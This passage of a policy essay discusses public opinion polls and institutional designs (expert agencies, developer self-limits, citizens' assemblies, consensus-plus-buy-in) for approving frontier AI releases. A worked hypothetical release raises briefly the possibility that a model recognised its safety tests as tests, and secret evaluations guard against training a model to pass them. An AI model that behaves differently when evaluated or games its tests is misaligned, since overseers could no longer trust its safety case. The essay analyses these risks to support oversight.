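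For a July report on American attitudes to AI, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked respondents how much of the policy debate should focus on science and how much on the public's values. The answers came to 57% for science and 42% for values. These are shares of the debate, so they don't mean that 57% of people would leave the decision to scientists. They suggest that the typical respondent wants a good deal of both.

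### How much risk would they accept?

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that most people would refuse that trade if asked. The polls support part of this claim.

Most Americans say they would give up some speed for safety. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025. Respondents were told that some experts had proposed temporarily pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until regulations are stronger, and 67% supported the pause, 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure. According to Austin, 63% supported a pause in AI development and data center construction in a 2026 *Wall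 Street Journal* poll, and 57% wanted immediate federal regulation. Austin gives no sample or dates for that poll, so it adds only a little to Verasight's result. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concludes from its September 2026 poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 about AI that matches human experts. A majority said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. Fewer than one in ten fully supported developing it.

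People who want confirmation first are asking for something much like a safety case, with the burden of proof on the developer. But the pollsters didn't define "safe" numerically or ask whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is acceptable, what benefits would justify it, or whether 1 in 10 million would be better. Someone who answers "only when it is safe" might accept the developer's figure in the invented release, or might think that safe means no risk at all, in which case no safety case could satisfy them. A regulator can tell from these polls which way most people would move a risk threshold, but not where they would set it.

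A better poll could use the design of the Swedish experiments. Researchers would describe the hypothetical release, ask people whether they want it to go ahead, and then randomly vary the risk, the benefits, who approves it and what they decide. Comparing approval by the company's executives with approval by an independent board would fill the largest gap in the existing experiments and show whether people who don't want the release care who approves it.

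For now, the public wants the government to have more control over AI but disapproves of how it uses the control it has. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll published in October. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party would handle it better. An official who approved the hypothetical release that month would have started with little public trust, and a well-run hearing would probably have won over few of the people who didn't want the release.

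## How could expert review and public decision be combined for frontier AI?

To win more trust than a hearing can, an official would have to change who decides. Four recent proposals would do this. One is an expert agency that answers to an elected legislature. Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed limits and outside checks for the industry they lead. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang want a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

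### How much power changes hands?

The Democracy Levels of Ovadya and colleagues can show how much power each design would transfer. The levels run from 0, where a company or government decides alone, to 5, where the public's own institutions control the whole process. They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, in which a driver gradually hands over control.

A developer could ask 500 people chosen by lot whether to release a model. At Level 1, the developer reads their advice but can ignore it. At Level 2, their decision takes effect unless the developer vetoes it by a process or criteria set beforehand. At Level 3, the developer has no veto, but it can still avoid asking them when it expects a decision it doesn't want. At Level 4, it can't avoid asking, because every model above a stated capability threshold triggers a vote. At Level 5, the developer can't choose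 the threshold either.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level may bind an organization to a bad decision if participants are uninformed, unrepresentative or easy to manipulate. They also allow different levels for different decisions, so a company could put decisions about its releases at Level 2 and the rules for its models' behavior at Level 4. For safety cases, this suggests giving the public a lot of power over how much risk is tolerable and much less over whether the argument is sound.

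### An agency under an elected legislature

In the most familiar design, a legislature sets a risk limit, or a procedure for setting one, and an agency of specialists decides whether each safety case meets the limit. The agency can refuse a release. Voters can replace the legislators, who can change the limit or the agency.

This gives experts a great deal of power. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick think a democrat can accept that. Estlund defends democracy partly because it doesn't permanently put some people under the rule of others. Landa and Pevnick reply that elected officials do rule the rest of us, since they have wide discretion between elections. They think representative government is better understood as a way of finding unusually competent rulers, and they describe two mechanisms that could produce them.

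One mechanism is "treatment", in which holding office changes how people behave. Officials usually want to keep their jobs, which gives them different incentives from private citizens. A legislator who must defend her vote on AI has a reason to study the subject that she wouldn't have as one voter among millions. The other mechanism is "selection", in which repeated elections bring forward people who are well suited to office.

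Neither mechanism needs an official test of competence, which reasonable people could dispute. Landa and Pevnick contrast this with an imaginary country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top 10% vote. Power would still pass from one group to another, but people could reasonably object to the test and suspect that the top scorers share a bias. In an ordinary election, everyone can use their own standard of competence, and each vote counts equally.

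Landa and Pevnick describe what well-designed institutions could achieve, and concede that many democracies fall well short. Their argument also needs to be extended before it can justify an AI agency, because regulators are appointed and voters control them only through the legislature. That indirect control may be enough if legislators can question and dismiss regulators, and the arrangement fits Viehoff's view that experts can fill offices whose authority comes from elsewhere.

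The bigger difficulty is that elections select good legislators only if voters can tell who has governed well. A legislature that set a recklessly high limit on the risk of rare catastrophes would probably reach the next election without an accident, and its members might get credit for faster medical progress. The agency could help by publishing near misses and dissenting opinions, which would give voters some evidence before a fatal accident.

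On the Democracy Levels, this design is close to Level 5 for setting the risk limit, since the public's representatives can rewrite the rules. For approving a particular release, it may be only Level 1 or even Level 0, because the agency can listen to bystanders and then overrule them.

### Limits that developers propose for themselves

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require this. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei rejects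 a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The length of the wait matters a good deal for outside review. METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment argument 67 days after the August report. A wait of 14 or 60 days from that report would have ended before the review appeared, while a wait of 90 days would have left about three weeks to act on what METR found.

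Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman propose a different scheme in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. According to Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, they want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Such a demonstration would be a kind of safety case, but the two principles don't specify who would judge it or how much risk could remain. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the limits as something for AI companies to agree on. Downes thinks the scheme amounts to no limits, presumably because the companies could keep raising them.

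OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show how much risk the public would tolerate. A perplexity limit is a capability threshold, and someone would still have to choose the risk threshold it is based on.

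Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. The charge is somewhat plausible, because a leading company can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a new one can. Amodei had already complained in September that people accused Anthropic of regulatory capture whenever it supported regulation.

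Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-protection. He says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies should be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for uniform federal rules and immunity from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

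Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a criticism of Amodei's September essay that still holds despite this defense. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, he could be the wrong person to decide how fast his own company may proceed.

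How much power the public would get depends on whether the proposals become law. Companies currently set their own limits (Level 0). If Congress enacted Amodei's principles and an independent agency enforced them, the result would be close to the first design. But companies can capture an agency too, especially in a field where most specialists have worked for them or hope to.

### A citizens' assembly for the whole world

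Landemore and Tang begin with the problem that companies and governments can't simply agree to slow down. American companies argue that China will win if they do, and each government fears giving the other an advantage. Landemore and Tang think this race is more like a "stag hunt" than a prisoner's dilemma, the common comparison, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all help, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

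An example shows how much trust this requires. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of six AI companies. Racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down is worth nothing unless all six do it. A company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all five others will do so is above 40%. If it is 80% confident in each of them independently, that chance is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so it races. At 90% confidence, the chance is about 59%, so it slows down.

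Better information could therefore change the result even without a world government to compel anyone. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators now working inside AI companies could provide some verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use, so the evaluators' reports won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

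The proposal depends on correct assumptions about what the players want. When President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, he said "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If a government values winning at 12 and a shared slowdown at 10, it will race even if it is certain that everyone else will stop. The assembly would then have to persuade that government that winning is worth less than it thinks. The assembly's members would also depend on evaluators for the facts, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to believe the assembly.

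Landemore gives a timetable for a related plan in an August essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, 2026). AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Over several years, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

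The constitution wouldn't be legally enforceable. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many governments violate but which still gives critics something to cite. She hopes countries that refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research or favorable chip deals. Such pressure might work for general principles over decades, but it wouldn't stop an imminent model release.

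Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the chatbot stage. The users of a few companies' products don't represent humanity, and a recent investigation by *The Economist* found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. She replies that early constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This reply is fair for a statement of principles but weaker for permission to run a lethal risk, because later corrections can't help people who have already died.

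A lottery also gives very few people any power, as Brennan and Freiman point out about lottery-based political systems in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy*. If an assembly had 1,000 seats and everyone alive were eligible, each person would have about a 1 in 8 million chance of a seat. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the scholarly focus on such assemblies and recommends more attention to lasting democratic publics. This criticism seems right about enforcement, because an assembly disbands after its last meeting, while a union, party or campaign group can keep complaining until somebody acts.

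A global assembly that only reported its conclusions would be at Level 1. It would reach Level 3 if governments agreed in advance to obey it.

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

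Requiring both scientific agreement and public support makes up for the weaknesses of each condition. The ban would stay if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public didn't want it, or if the public wanted a system that scientists thought dangerous. Developers would have to wait until both conditions were met, so the burden of proof would be on them.

The Statement doesn't say who would decide that the conditions had been met. Scientists could reach a consensus because the evidence is strong or because they share a mistaken assumption. One candidate for assessing that consensus is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations established in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The panel's job is to assess evidence, so somebody else would have to enforce the ban.

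"Buy-in" is even harder to define, because it could mean anything from a favorable opinion poll to a referendum. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls are strong evidence that public support is missing now, but they don't show what would count as having it. Buy-in is also a form of perceived legitimacy, so a good advertising campaign could produce it even if nobody had heard the evidence against the system.

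The design would reach Level 3 if governments measured buy-in with a binding vote, or Level 4 if every proposal triggered one. The design would be at Level 1 if governments relied on polls that officials could interpret as they liked.

| Design | Judges the evidence | Sets the tolerable risk | Can refuse | Left out | Democracy Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency under a legislature | The agency's specialists | The legislature | The agency | People abroad, and children except through adults | Near 5 for the limit, 0 or 1 for each release |
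| Developers' limits | Company staff and outside evaluators | The companies, until a law passes | The companies now, and the government under Amodei's law | Nearly everyone outside the companies | 0 now |
| Global citizens' assembly | Evaluators, who report to the members | The members | Nobody, unless governments agree to obey the members | Everyone the lottery doesn't choose | 1, or 3 if governments agree to obey |
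| Consensus and buy-in | Scientists | The public, by giving or withholding support | Scientists or the public | People who would benefit sooner | Between 1 and 4, depending on how governments measure buy-in |

### Himmelreich's case against participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes five objections to the general idea of involving more people in more decisions about AI. The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real demand for legitimation. Participation duplicates existing institutions. It takes a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own. It is morally shortsighted, since a popular process can overlook important problems. And it is the wrong response to the injustices that make people want it.

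The objection about legitimation has some force when a company is choosing a chatbot's tone of voice, but much less when a release could kill bystanders, who are owed a justification even though nobody has given them an order. The charge of duplication is stronger in Europe, where the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, than in the United States. No one outside Anthropic could veto its decision in August, so an American agency with that power would be new.

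A more serious objection is that public participation takes time and money. Only about 1 in 40 of the people invited to the Swiss assembly volunteered to give up two weekends, and people with several jobs or small children are probably the least able to take part. Organizers can cover wages and childcare, but not for every release by every company. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes cost companies much less than a forced reorganization or a collapse in public trust would. This addresses the companies' costs but does little to reduce the burden on participants.

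The public also overlooks things, though experts do too, as the Nimrod case showed. Public participation can't by itself fix an injustice, such as a model that works badly for poor people, but it can give them a way to demand a fix.

Himmelreich's conclusion is less hostile to democracy than his title suggests. He wants to make the administrators and executives who already make collective decisions more democratic. This is largely the first design, and it leaves room for an assembly on the few questions that need one, such as how much risk to tolerate.

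### Can the public keep up?

In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and AI to the impatient hobbits around him. If a company releases several models a year, an assembly that takes a year to report will always be discussing an old model.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests a good way to handle emergencies. An assembly would set limits in advance, officials would act quickly within them, and an assembly would later review whether they had acted legitimately. The agency could apply the limits to each new model, and the public would need to meet only when it was time to revise them.

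Companies can also change the pace of releases. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which is longer than South Korea's panel spent on its month of studying briefing materials and its final three-day meeting. Recruiting the panel and preparing the materials would take longer, but a company that can wait six weeks for its own reasons can't easily argue that it has no time to consult others.

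### Can outsiders check what they can't publish?

Some evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that learns them can train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept the model itself hidden. The researchers limited what each side could see of the code and used a hardware check to confirm what was running.

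This is progress, since evaluators have normally had to send a company their questions in readable form. But the pilot couldn't verify everything, and it still required trusting Google at some points. Although the approach solves the problem for auditors, the public would still have to trust the auditor about the answers, even if they no longer had to worry that Google had seen the questions.

An assembly or a legislative committee could see more evidence if its members promised to keep it confidential. The members should at least be told what kind of evidence the developer withheld from them, as METR told its readers in October. If the whole safety case depends on the withheld evidence, they can reasonably refuse to endorse the case.

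### Could somebody rig the answer?

A developer's confident specialist may be able to persuade a lay panel of something false, and existing research doesn't show how well panels resist this. One protection is to let the dissenting reviewers choose half the witnesses. Another is to leave technical questions out of the panel's decision. Ovadya and colleagues include robustness against manipulation among the qualities a process needs before anyone gives it more power.

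Using AI to summarize what participants said adds a newer danger. Landemore worries that a single model would produce only one draft and one set of justifications, all from a company with a stake in the outcome. A debate among several models might leave a record of their disagreements, though a few companies would still control the models. A simpler safeguard is to publish the participants' own words, so that anyone can compare them with the summary.

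Officials and agencies can also be pressured, so the risk of manipulation isn't in general a reason to prefer them to a panel chosen by lottery. A lobbyist can spend years getting to know a regulator, but doesn't know who will sit on a panel until the lottery is held. But once the names are known, a panel of 40 amateurs may be easier to influence than a professional staff.

The organizer can also rig a consultation by ignoring it. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* program in 2023, writes that the program chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants but stayed far smaller than OpenAI's reach could have supported. She adds that a small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts, although the company had tested public input three years earlier. Both companies could have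 kept consulting the public but chose not to make it a requirement.

The best reply to this objection is for the company to commit in advance. At Level 1, a company loses nothing by asking, but at Level 4 it has to ask when the condition is met and obey the answer. Ovadya and colleagues stress that the company must also be able to bind itself, technically or legally, so a press release isn't enough.

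### What about people abroad?

A national vote can't represent people in other countries, and if people can copy a model, the most permissive country may end up deciding for everyone. Suppose ten countries each review the same unsound safety case, and each has an independent 90% chance of rejecting it. If one approval is enough to release the model to the world, the chance that at least one country approves it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

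Requiring all ten to agree would nearly eliminate that mistake but would block many sound cases. If each country correctly accepts a sound case 90% of the time, all ten will accept it only about 35% of the time. An international agreement would need a rule between these two, perhaps one that lets a few countries together suspend a release while they check the evidence.

No institution has that power now. Stokel-Walker reports that all 193 members of the United Nations adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and that the organization later added a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to its scientific panel. These give people outside the United States and China a place to be heard, at about Level 1. A global assembly would do so more directly. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for choosing citizens by lot, and *Could a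 Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organizers were setting up a global assembly that would begin with climate change. Like the United Nations, the assembly would depend on national governments to enforce its decisions.

### The invented release under each design

In the invented release, the fourth reviewer accepts only that the risk is below 1 in 100, because the model may have recognized the tests. Suppose the legislature requires 99% confidence that a model's risk is below 1 in 10,000, the developer's own figure. The agency can't honestly report 99% confidence while the fourth reviewer's objection stands, so it refuses the release or allows a trial in a few hospitals. The developer can then run tests that the model can't recognize, and the agency can approve the release if the results persuade the fourth reviewer.

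Under the developers' current proposals, the release would probably go ahead. The fourth reviewer might be one of the evaluators working inside the company and could publish the objection, but that wouldn't stop the executives. The wait of 60 to 90 days wouldn't help either, because it applies only to using a model to build its successor. OpenAI's scheme would require the developer to demonstrate its safeguards only if the model passed the next capability threshold, and a model can be dangerous in one respect without being unusually intelligent. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could perhaps have blocked the model's training if somebody had noticed the danger that early.

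A global assembly could hear all four reviewers and recommend waiting for better tests. The developer could ignore the recommendation unless a government had promised to enforce it. The assembly would be more useful if it had met a year earlier and concluded that no developer should release a potentially lethal model based on tests the model might recognize as tests. An agency in any country could then have adopted that rule.

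The Statement on Superintelligence wouldn't cover this model unless it outperformed all humans at nearly everything. If the statement's two conditions did apply, the release would meet neither, because the reviewers disagree about the central point and the public hasn't shown strong support. Even if the fourth reviewer were persuaded, the release would still need strong public support.

| Design | While the fourth reviewer dissents | After better tests persuade the fourth reviewer |
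|---|---|---|
| Agency under a legislature | Refusal or a small trial | Approval |
| Developers' limits, without a law | Probably release, with the dissent on record | Release |
| Global citizens' assembly | Advice to wait, which the developer can ignore | Advice to proceed, perhaps with conditions |
| Consensus and buy-in, if they applied | Refusal | Refusal until the public supports it |

The fourth reviewer's dissent determines the result only when the agency decides, and only because of the limit the legislature chose. With a limit of 1 in a million, the agency would have to refuse even if all four reviewers agreed with the developer, since the developer claims to have shown only that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. With a limit of 1 in 50, the agency could approve the release even if the fourth reviewer was right. A patient waiting for the new medicine and a bystander who will never need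 it might accept the agency's reading of the evidence but want very different limits.
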